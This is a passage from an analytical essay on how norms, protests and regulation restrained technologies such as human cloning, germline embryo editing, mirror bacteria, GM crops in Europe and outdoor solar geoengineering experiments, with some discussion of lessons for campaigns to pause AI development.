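The restraint on human cloning is a weaker success than it looks because few people were tempted. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts at fusing an egg with a donor cell. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. They had placed 79 embryos in surrogate mothers, which led to two healthy births. A doctor who tried this with people should expect many miscarriages and perhaps some badly damaged children, and most infertile couples have safer options. Disgust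 at the idea surely helped, and it made governments act quickly. But the assumption that human cloning would stay difficult and unprofitable has also held so far.

### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

A change to an embryo's DNA can end up in every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit it. Until 2012, such changes were hard to make precisely because researchers had to redesign proteins for each new target in the DNA, which took skill and often thousands of dollars. CRISPR, the tool that Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described that year, uses the same cutting protein for every target. The researcher orders a short, inexpensive strand of RNA that matches the target and guides the protein to it. A competent graduate student can learn the method.

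Doudna soon became worried about the editing of embryos. In January 2015 she held a small meeting in Napa, California, with Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. That December, Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" for the particular use. They did not specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. They allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue.

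A norm like this becomes harder to keep as more people become able to break it, even if scientists are as responsible as before. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable laboratory independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the norm in any year. The chance that none breaks it in three years is about 94 per cent with 20 laboratories (0.999⁶⁰) and about 5 per cent with 1,000 laboratories (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

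The norm lasted almost exactly three years, until November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls who had already been born. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already reliably prevent infection through sperm, so the girls had no medical need for the edit. He did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give protection, and his data suggested that the twins' cells did not all carry the same changes. A third edited child was born in 2019.

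He Jiankui knew about the norm. He cited a 2017 report by the US national academies in support of his project, which would permit trials of embryo editing for serious diseases under strict conditions. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself and used a forged ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of or suspected his plans. Some had advised him against the work, but none alerted the public. Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation and blamed a lack of openness.

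Colleagues found out what He Jiankui was doing but did not stop him, contrary to the assumption that they would stop a violator. The NIH also lacked the leverage it had in the 1970s, because He did not need its grants. A Chinese court punished him only after the births, sentencing him in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

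In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Charpentier and Berg, asked governments to declare a fixed-term moratorium, perhaps five years long, on creating edited babies. Doudna did not sign, saying the proposal largely repeated earlier statements. The prospect of punishment probably deterred scientists more than the wording of these statements did. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos, his country's health ministry called such work premature, and he did not go ahead. In the seven years after He's announcement, no one credibly claimed to have repeated his experiment.

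In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards heritable editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, who trained in Doudna's laboratory, said the company would first study whether editing could be safe and would not proceed if it could not.

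These companies can't get permission for a trial in the United States, because Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering one. They could try elsewhere, and Preventive reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly work on treatments that make genetic changes patients don't pass on to their children, and a scandal over edited babies could easily damage that business. In the 1970s the prospect of profit weakened support for banning recombinant DNA, whereas companies have commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a moratorium on embryo editing.

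### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. With minor exceptions, living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make small proteins and pieces of DNA in the opposite form. The body's enzymes do not fit these mirror molecules and so break them down slowly, which could help drugs last longer. A mirror bacterium would be an entire cell built this way, and nobody has made one or is close to doing so.

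In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror cell could be extraordinarily dangerous, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside their article. They were especially worried that it could evade the immune system, which recognises many germs by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the fragments to start a stronger response, but they would struggle to cut mirror proteins. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, animals and plants without much resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

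The most obvious objection to the warning is that a mirror bacterium would also have trouble eating, since most food has the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on light and carbon dioxide would need hardly any food from other organisms. How fast a mirror bacterium would grow in a real body or soil remains uncertain, and nobody can test it directly without making one. The Asilomar participants faced the same difficulty, but they had a much better idea of what an ordinary bacterium would do.

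The group asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop work on mirror-image drugs. They also rejected the solution Brenner had promoted in 1975, which was to use bacteria with built-in weaknesses. They thought even a weakened mirror bacterium would be too dangerous, because people might make mistakes with it or deliberately remove the weaknesses.

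Some of the scientists had work to lose, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had received a grant to work towards a mirror cell and gave up the project when she learned of the risks. Most of the others sacrificed little. The technical report put a mirror bacterium at least a decade away, so a halt in 2024, unlike the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, did not delay their next papers.

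Established institutions have supported the warning. In February 2025 participants at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year, and the British government's science office published a note on the danger. But at the end of 2025 restraint still depended on recommendations and the decisions of individual funders. The American funding ban of July 2026 covers all biological agents, so it may well apply to a mirror bacterium. But its list of forbidden outcomes mostly concerns changes to existing agents, and a mirror bacterium would be a new one.

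There is more disagreement about where the halt should begin. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect should not stop research on molecules. His enzymes can copy mirror DNA and make mirror RNA, which is useful for medicine but is also something a mirror cell would need to do. The most sensitive step is probably making a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a laboratory with a mirror version could make mirror proteins in quantity instead of assembling each one chemically. If funders stop short of the ribosome, they leave a wide gap between the permitted work and a living mirror cell. A later halt would depend much more on nobody taking the remaining steps.

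The plan assumes that these steps will stay difficult and expensive enough for funders to notice anyone who attempts them. This has been true so far. But many laboratories are trying, for good reasons, to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, and once one succeeds, a determined group could try the same method with mirror-image parts.

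## Genetically modified crops in Europe

The rules that followed Asilomar governed recombinant DNA inside laboratories. By the mid-1990s companies were using the technique to make genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes that scientists have added or altered. These crops were meant for open fields and shops, so farmers and shoppers, as well as scientists, had to accept the technique. American farmers adopted GM crops faster than almost any earlier technology. European governments had begun to approve them too, but within about three years most European supermarkets had dropped them and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new ones. European farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize.

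### The first shipments and the food scares

In the spring of 1996 the EU approved imports of Roundup Ready soya, which the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The first shiploads arrived that autumn. American traders had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid the GM beans. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* reports that the issue gained attention in Britain in 1997 and 1998, when people learned that unlabelled GM soya was already on the shelves.

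British consumers had a recent reason to distrust official reassurances about food. In March 1996, after insisting for years that beef was safe, British ministers announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people and caused a fatal brain disease. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the same government was now vouching for GM soya. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) quotes a woman in north London who said in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry."

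The cloning of Dolly the sheep brought further alarming headlines in February 1997. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiment. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society later judged the experiment flawed, but by then newspapers were running campaigns against "Frankenstein food". In the EU's opinion surveys between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, and from a third to just over half in Britain, while in the Netherlands it stayed close to a quarter.

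Researchers disagree about how the press contributed to the hostility. The social psychologist George Gaskell found that hostility grew with the amount of coverage, whatever its tone, while Harrison thinks the tone mattered more. In both explanations, the technology was not the only cause. From 1996 British supermarkets stocked a tomato paste in cans that advertised its GM tomatoes, and it sold well until the panic of 1999.

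### Why supermarkets gave way

Monsanto expected the unease to pass. According to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, its chairman told shareholders that GM seed had the most successful launch of any technology ever, "including the plow". A spokeswoman told British campaigners that people would have the soya "whether they like it or not".

In March 1998, the British supermarket chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. By spring 1999, nearly every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise.

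Activists had found that supermarkets were the weak point in the supply chain. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers, who sell to food processors, who sell to supermarkets. Each business depends on the next one's custom, so when a supermarket refuses an ingredient, the seed company loses sales too. After two decades of mergers, a few European chains bought so much food that their suppliers had to meet their demands. Those chains also competed fiercely on quality, so none wanted to be the last to sell GM food. Mohorčich adds that the chains could easily buy non-GM soya elsewhere, while Monsanto had no other way to reach European shoppers.

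It was also cheap for supermarkets to give way. In an invented example, if soya ingredients cost a supermarket 1 per cent of its sales and non-GM soya costs a tenth more, switching costs 0.1 per cent of sales. If the supermarket keeps 20 pence of every pound after paying its suppliers, losing one customer in a hundred costs 0.2 per cent of sales, twice as much. Few customers would complain about the switch, because GM soya had saved farmers some work but gave shoppers no benefit they could taste or see.

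Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers industry structure a primary reason for the European movement's success. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, find that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible effect over the same years. American retailers were less concentrated than their suppliers, so they had less power to dictate ingredients. The same pressure did work where a few American buyers dominated a market. Farmers stopped planting a GM potato after restaurant chains and caterers began to worry that campaigners would target their French fries.

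### The moratorium, the trade dispute and the opt-out

Companies also needed the EU's permission. An applicant sent its evidence to the authorities of one member country, and the other countries could object or ask for more. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were willing to do so, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied them with scientific papers and experts. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were easy to criticise because they were so sketchy. By late 1998 the approval process had stalled.

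In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of governments, enough to block an approval, which needed 62. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops itself when governments deadlocked, as it had with a GM maize in January 1997. Most governments had opposed that approval, and Austria and Luxembourg had promptly banned the maize at home. The Commission did not override a deadlock again until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. Nobody formally enacted the moratorium in between, so writers give it slightly different dates.

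Europe was able to resist GM crops partly because of protest and partly because many of its farmers had little to gain from them. A government that rejected Monsanto's crops therefore offended few voters. The early GM crops were mainly soya, maize, cotton and oilseed rape, and Europe grows little soya or cotton. The insect-resistant maize helps most where a moth called the corn borer is a serious pest, as in parts of Spain, where farmers do plant it.

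The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The decision changed little, because the EU had already resumed approving imports, several governments kept their bans anyway, and the ruling could not make Europeans buy the food.

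Approval to grow GM crops remained almost impossible to get. A potato that produced starch for industry was approved in 2010, but its maker, BASF, withdrew it two years later, and an EU court then annulled the approval. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Supporters hoped that governments able to ban a crop at home would stop blocking its approval for the rest of the EU. Nineteen of the 28 members opted out within months, two of them for only part of their territory, and European farmers have not planted any new GM crop since.

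### Lessons that Harrison draws for protesters

Harrison's estimate for Germany's nuclear exit came from a few hours of reading, but the study of the GM protests drew on 70 to 80 hours studying the GM literature and a survey of six historians. Its main question is whether protest could pause American AI development within about five years. Harrison spent only about ten hours on research into protest movements in general, and is less confident of the lessons for AI.

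Harrison found that the movement did not need huge crowds or a real GM disaster. Small stunts drew wide coverage, and Harrison found no GM protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. The campaigners had allies in government, notably Green parties, and many places to apply pressure, since a win in one country could spread to the whole EU. Some activists destroyed test crops, often secretly, to make research more expensive. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

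Harrison argues that anger at an injustice mobilises people better than arguments about risk. GM campaigners had a villain in Monsanto, which some called "Monsatan", while AI protesters tended to quote probabilities of extinction and blame an arms race. Harrison advises AI protesters to criticise executives who admit the danger and build the technology anyway. The GM coalition included environmentalists, consumer groups, farmers and religious groups. Harrison thinks artists are the most promising allies for AI protesters, and doubts that campaigners against biased algorithms will join, since some of them dismiss the fear of extinction. Harrison also advises against sabotaging the chip supply, which would probably alienate supporters and provoke a crackdown.

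Harrison admits to having taken part in AI protests. A larger weakness is that a study of one successful campaign cannot show how often similar campaigns fail. In a broader comparison of technologies, Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, but this estimate is a judgement not based on any calculation. Harrison also acknowledges that the analogy with AI has limits. No government thought its security depended on GM soya, and AI developers in 2023 were deliberately operating at a loss, so they had less to fear from a boycott than a supermarket did. Harrison concluded that the lack of political allies outweighed the reasons for optimism at that time.

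### Where the crops went instead

While Europe resisted GM crops, the world's GM farmland grew from 27.8 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. It reached 185 million in 2016, with nearly four-fifths of it in the United States, Brazil and Argentina. European resistance did not drive most of this planting abroad, since American farmers had started before Europe closed its market and would surely have continued. It more clearly drove research abroad. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, citing the lack of acceptance in Europe.

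Europe also went on using the crops. It imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year for animal feed, mostly from countries where nearly all soya is GM. EU law does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. Some supermarkets tried to keep GM soya out of feed as well, and Just Food reports that Iceland bought 6,000 tons of non-GM soya to help its suppliers switch. But in 2013 several large British chains dropped their promise of non-GM poultry feed, saying that supplies had become too scarce. Resistance to nuclear power also weakened once the substitute was hard to get.

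European resistance to GM crops also influenced decisions in other countries. Farmers outside the EU avoided GM seed for fear that European buyers would reject their harvest. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize as aid, partly on health grounds and partly to protect its exports. European caution could deprive people in poorer countries of food they needed, though it posed little risk to Europeans' own food supply.

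### Safety, cost and consent

The main scientific bodies have found no sign that approved GM crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. CAST, an American association of agricultural scientists, cites statements saying so from the US National Academy of Sciences, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association. In 2010 the European Commission drew the same general conclusion from 25 years of research it had funded. A large National Academies review in 2016 also agreed about health, but it found little evidence that the crops had made American yields grow faster, and it described weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers as a major problem for farmers.

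If the crops are safe, delaying them does harm. The best-known claim of such harm concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade's delay. They assumed that the rice was ready and that only opposition held it back. But early versions contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders struggled to match the yields of local varieties. Opponents did slow the rice down, and a Philippine court halted its cultivation in the Philippines in 2024, but breeding problems caused some of the loss that Wesseler and Zilberman attributed to opposition.

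Many opponents would reply that safety was never their only objection. A report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament warns that genetic technology can lock farmers into an "input-dependent technology treadmill" and calls for a broad democratic debate first. Critics particularly dislike patents, which let a few companies control seed that farmers might otherwise save and replant. They also resented having no choice about the soya of 1996. Feeding studies could not resolve these complaints about power and consent, so scientists who kept repeating that the food was safe often did not address their critics' objections.

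Still, the complaint about consent supports labels more than a halt, because labels let each shopper decide without imposing one choice on everyone, including the farmers who wanted the seed. Resistance may also have helped the large companies it was aimed at, a possibility explored in *Did Greenpeace reinforce Monsanto's market position?*. Strict rules make approval expensive, and large companies can afford that more easily than universities or small breeders. Seed companies were also merging for other reasons, so nobody knows how much the rules contributed.

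Campaigners in Europe defeated a rich industry within a few years, but the evidence suggests that the food they kept off the shelves was safe to eat. Mad cow disease, a cloned sheep and an arrogant company turned shoppers against genetically modified crops, and would have turned them against a harmful crop in much the same way. This is a problem for anyone hoping that back-pressure will stop dangerous technologies, because the public responded to cues that had little to do with the size of the danger.

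### Gene editing and the rules of 2026

The EU's 2001 law on GM organisms regulated plants mainly by how they were made. It exempted plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes random mutations, because that method had a long record of safe use. CRISPR later let breeders make one small change at a chosen place in the genome, often one that radiation or nature could also have produced. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the strict GM rules nevertheless applied to plants edited this way.

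That ruling was difficult to enforce. An older GM crop usually contains a stretch of DNA from another species that laboratories can detect in a shipment, but an edited plant may differ from its parent by only a few letters of DNA. Even if a test finds these changes, it may not show whether they came from a laboratory or from a natural mutation. Containment under the law depended on inspectors being able to recognise a GM plant, which they could not do for many edited plants.

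On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation for plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), which include gene editing. The regulation creates two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few, and of a kind that conventional breeding could produce | More extensive or complex |
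| Route to market | Officials verify the category, then mostly treat the plant as conventional | Risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules |
| Labels | On seed bags | On products all the way to the shopper |
| National bans on growing | No special right | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Banned, though unavoidable traces are acceptable | Banned |

The old opposition still influenced the result. *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, in The Brussels Times, reports that at Parliament's request, a plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes its own insecticide cannot be NGT-1, however small the change to its DNA. Those two traits account for most of the GM crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, adds that edited farm animals and microorganisms get no easier route. Gene editing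 therefore only partly escaped the older category in which the Court had placed it, and even that took eight years and a new law.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the GM rules. The European Commission still has to adopt detailed rules on how officials will verify a plant's category. England has loosened its own rules separately, but the High Court found that ministers had not properly assessed the effects. FarmingUK's *Gene-edited food labelling row returns after court ruling* (2026) reports a renewed argument over labels.

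Opponents are also asking the EU's courts to annul the regulation. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* describes lawsuits by the Slovak government and organic breeders. In taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, Gerd Winter, a lawyer for a group of GM-free companies and farm associations, says that counting altered letters of DNA is misleading because a small change can have a large effect on a plant. He also expects pollen from NGT-1 plants to spread their genes into conventional and organic crops. If he is right, annulling the regulation after 2028 could stop new approvals, but inspectors would struggle to find the plants that had already spread.

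## Solar geoengineering: research halted at universities, resumed by others

European campaigners drove GM crops out of shops that already sold them. Opponents of solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, have intervened much earlier, mostly by fighting experiments. They helped stop the best-known outdoor experiments that universities planned. Since 2022, start-ups and a British government agency have taken up outdoor work.

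### How the cooling would work

The most studied version of the proposal would imitate volcanic eruptions by using aircraft or balloons to release sulphur or another reflective material into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it sent about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere. The sulphur formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5 °C over the following year.

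In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen used the Pinatubo eruption to estimate how much sulphur would offset 1.4 watts per square metre of warming. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of sulphur remained in the stratosphere and produced a cooling of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. At that rate, offsetting 1.4 watts would take about 1.9 million tonnes. Particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, so maintaining that amount would require adding 1 to 2 million tonnes a year. People already emit 55 million tonnes a year near the ground, where the particles last only about a week.

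Crutzen chose 1.4 watts to offset the warming that cleaning up air pollution would cause. Sulphur from burning coal and oil contributes to pollution that kills more than 500,000 people a year, but it also shades the planet. A few per cent of that sulphur, placed much higher in the atmosphere, could replace the lost shade. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take far more, about 5.3 million tonnes kept permanently aloft.

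The particles could also damage the ozone layer, whiten the sky and shift rainfall. Crutzen saw an advantage in being able to stop at short notice, after which the atmosphere would recover within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had built up in the meantime, the warming that the particles had offset would return just as quickly. Shutting the technology down, normally the last resort of containment, could then cause a disaster.

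### Who would gain from it

AI Impacts estimates that putting particles in the stratosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at least 100 times the direct cost. Side effects such as lower solar power output and possibly smaller harvests might cost up to another $100 billion a year. The benefit would still be at least nine times the total cost.

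Those able to carry out solar geoengineering have much less to gain. AI Impacts estimates the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with dykes for the same money or less. A big oil company could perhaps afford the particles, but Korzekwa remarks that an executive who paid for them would sound like a villain.

A single country's gain also depends heavily on the price. Crutzen, using an estimate from 1992, put the cost at $25 billion to $50 billion a year. The world would still gain far more than it spent at that price, but a country acting alone might well lose money. Korzekwa can't say whether the incentive to deploy is closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this uncertainty the main reason to doubt that cases like this one show strong resistance. Warming is not yet very expensive either, so it is unsurprising that no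 government has deployed the particles. The shortage of experiments is harder to explain, because a small one costs very little.

### The taboo and Crutzen's essay

The idea was decades old when Crutzen wrote about it. Advisers to the US president had suggested in 1965 that reflective particles spread over the oceans could counteract warming. No law prevented anyone from studying such schemes, but few climate scientists wanted to. In June 2006 RealClimate (2006), a website run by climate scientists, said geoengineering was generally seen as "fringe entertainment at best". Many also feared that a cheap remedy would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that it took him a couple of days to read every paper ever published on geoengineering.

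Crutzen was hard to dismiss because he had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone. He called the political response to greenhouse gases "grossly disappointing" and wrote that research on the stratospheric scheme "should not be tabooed". The journal *Climatic Change* published his essay in 2006 with six critical commentaries. He still thought cutting emissions would be much better. He wanted researchers to start with computer models and move to small atmospheric tests only if the results were encouraging.

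Korzekwa writes that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years, based on counts from Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014). Their paper, *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, reports 16 publications on solar geoengineering from 1990 to 2007, fewer than one a year, followed by 15 articles in 2008 alone and 49 publications in 2013. By this count the rise was about seventeenfold in two years and more than fiftyfold in seven.

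Crutzen may get too much credit. Political scientist Ina Möller points out in SRM360's collection that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were already holding workshops and writing reports on the subject in 2003 and 2004. Oldham and colleagues also found a jump in 2008 in papers on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which Crutzen had not proposed. Interest in the whole field was evidently growing, though his reputation surely made it easier for cautious scientists to join.

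The taboo on publishing weakened, but resistance to outdoor work continued. In 2010 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined, adopted a de facto moratorium on climate engineering. The ETC Group, a small organisation that campaigns against new technologies, helped bring it about. According to Harvard's Salata Institute (2024), the world spent only about $95 million on solar geoengineering research from 2008 to 2021, less than $7 million a year.

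### Two bathfuls of water in Norfolk

In 2010 British research councils chose to fund a university project, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its engineers were studying whether a balloon could hold up a hose about 20 kilometres long. As a first step, they planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a field in Norfolk and pump 150 litres of water up to it.

The project's main funder insisted on a review before the flight. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016), in *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, report that the funder's staff worried about public controversy and that interviewees often mentioned GM crops. In June 2011 a panel judged the test against five criteria, found that it met two, and gave it a "pass pending". One panel member took this to mean that the team would pass if it gave adequate answers on the other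 three. The scientists seem to have thought they had passed and had some paperwork to finish.

On 14 September the universities announced that the test would take place within months. On 26 September campaign groups wrote to the energy secretary to object, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed their letter. The funder postponed the test on 29 September to allow more consultation. Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011) that the review panel had recommended the delay and that the team supported it.

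The team had meanwhile learned that somebody had applied to patent the balloon system before the project began, though all the team's members had agreed not to profit from their results. *A charter for geoengineering* names the applicants as Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE originated. Watson called off the test on 16 May 2012. In *Testbed news* (2012) he cited the patent and the lack of international rules as reasons. The consultation would also take so long that the results would come too late to be useful.

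*A charter for geoengineering* describes the patent as a decisive factor, while Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that the funder had still not approved the test. Harrison guesses that protest made cancellation 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. The panel had asked for more work three months before the campaigners' letter, so the letter cannot have been the original cause. But the patent was damaging partly because outsiders already suspected the project's motives. A funder less worried about the public might have told the team to complete the paperwork and go ahead with the test.

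*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) draws on 29 interviews with campaigners, scientists and others, who largely agreed that the water test posed no direct environmental risk. One of them explained that the trial "was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". E-PEACE, an American experiment that released particles outdoors at about the same time to study clouds, attracted less attention. It was also relevant to geoengineering, but its scientists did not describe it that way. When opposition depends on a project's stated purpose, researchers have a reason not to mention geoengineering.

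### Harvard and the Saami Council

Researchers on Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) wanted to release a kilogram or two of reflective mineral dust about 20 kilometres up and study how it behaved. They first had to test the equipment. Their American balloon operator could not provide a launch, so they arranged a test flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. The flight would have released nothing, and the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory in charge, pointed out that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019.

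Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. In late February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups asked Harvard's advisory committee to cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. Geoengineering Monitor's *Saami Council Requesting Cancellation of Plans for Geoengineering Related Test Flights* (2021) reported the letter on 16 March 2021, although Harrison dates it to February 2022. Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation dropped the flight at the end of March 2021.

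The letter is a better explanation for the cancellation here than in the case of SPICE. The decision came within weeks of the letter, the researchers had no patent dispute, and the advisory committee now wanted public consultation in Sweden that included Indigenous people. Harrison estimates that protest made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. The coalition was broad, and newspapers could present the dispute as Indigenous people against a rich American university with money from Bill Gates.

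The reason SCoPEx never flew anywhere else is less clear. The Harvard Crimson reported that the team was considering a move to the United States, where the Saami Council would have had less influence. In August 2023 the researchers told the committee that they had suspended the work, and Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, who led it, said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". The ETC Group (2024) called the decision a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, also blames the opposition for the lack of field tests. The opposition had certainly delayed the researchers by three years, and few university scientists can spend that long on an experiment that produces no data.

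### A fortnight later, in Alameda

On 2 April 2024, about two weeks after Harvard's announcement, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were working on marine cloud brightening, which would use tiny salt particles to make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. In this test, they were studying only how the sprayer's mist behaved in outdoor air.

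The researchers had kept the plan quiet, so city officials learned of it from the press and ordered a halt in May. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the spraying resume. The secrecy had backfired, and it meant the researchers could not say, as Harvard's team could, that they had been open with everyone.

Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, told Undark in *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) that people have a "very well-founded anxiety" about what such experiments will lead to next. Journalists later obtained records showing that the team had discussed a much larger test over about 3,900 square miles of ocean.

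### People outside the university norm

Opponents could put pressure on each of the halted projects. SPICE needed its funder's approval, SCoPEx had an advisory committee and a Swedish launch site, and the Alameda team needed the city's permission. University researchers also care what their colleagues think. The containment assumption was that anyone able to attempt an outdoor test would need such permissions and have a similar reputation to protect.

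That claim was already false by October 2021, when an independent researcher in Britain secretly launched a balloon with less than $1,000 of equipment. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur from balloons in Mexico. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions, and according to Harrison it had raised $750,000. Each flight released less than 10 grams of sulphur, which an airliner emits in about six seconds. At that rate, the company would need more than 100 billion flights to deliver a million tonnes. It could break the norm with very little money, but its flights were too small to have a noticeable cooling effect.

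Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American company, is more serious. It raised $60 million in 2025, almost two-thirds of what the whole world spent on solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2021. Chalmin, who writes for a group that opposes the technology, says in *Geoengineering the Stratosphere* that this is the field's largest funding round so far and that the money is for outdoor experiments. Chalmin also reports that total funding for solar geoengineering nearly tripled that year. Stardust is developing its own reflective particle and hopes that governments will eventually pay for it. Its business depends on owning this invention, even though a patent helped to end SPICE in 2012.

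Public money has returned too. In 2012 a publicly funded British experiment to spray two bathfuls of water into the air did not go ahead. In May 2025 a different public funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to back risky projects, announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. A few include small outdoor experiments. One team planned to send mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back without releasing any. Others would spray seawater or thicken Arctic sea ice. ARIA promised to consult local people and publish environmental assessments before any outdoor work.

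The university cancellations appear to have pushed the work elsewhere, but the evidence is thin. A co-founder of Make Sunsets has said that a science-fiction novel helped inspire the company, and rising temperatures would have attracted investors even if Harvard had flown its balloon. The cancellations probably did leave a gap, since governments had few field results to use when a company presented its own.

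### Bans in Mexico and three American states

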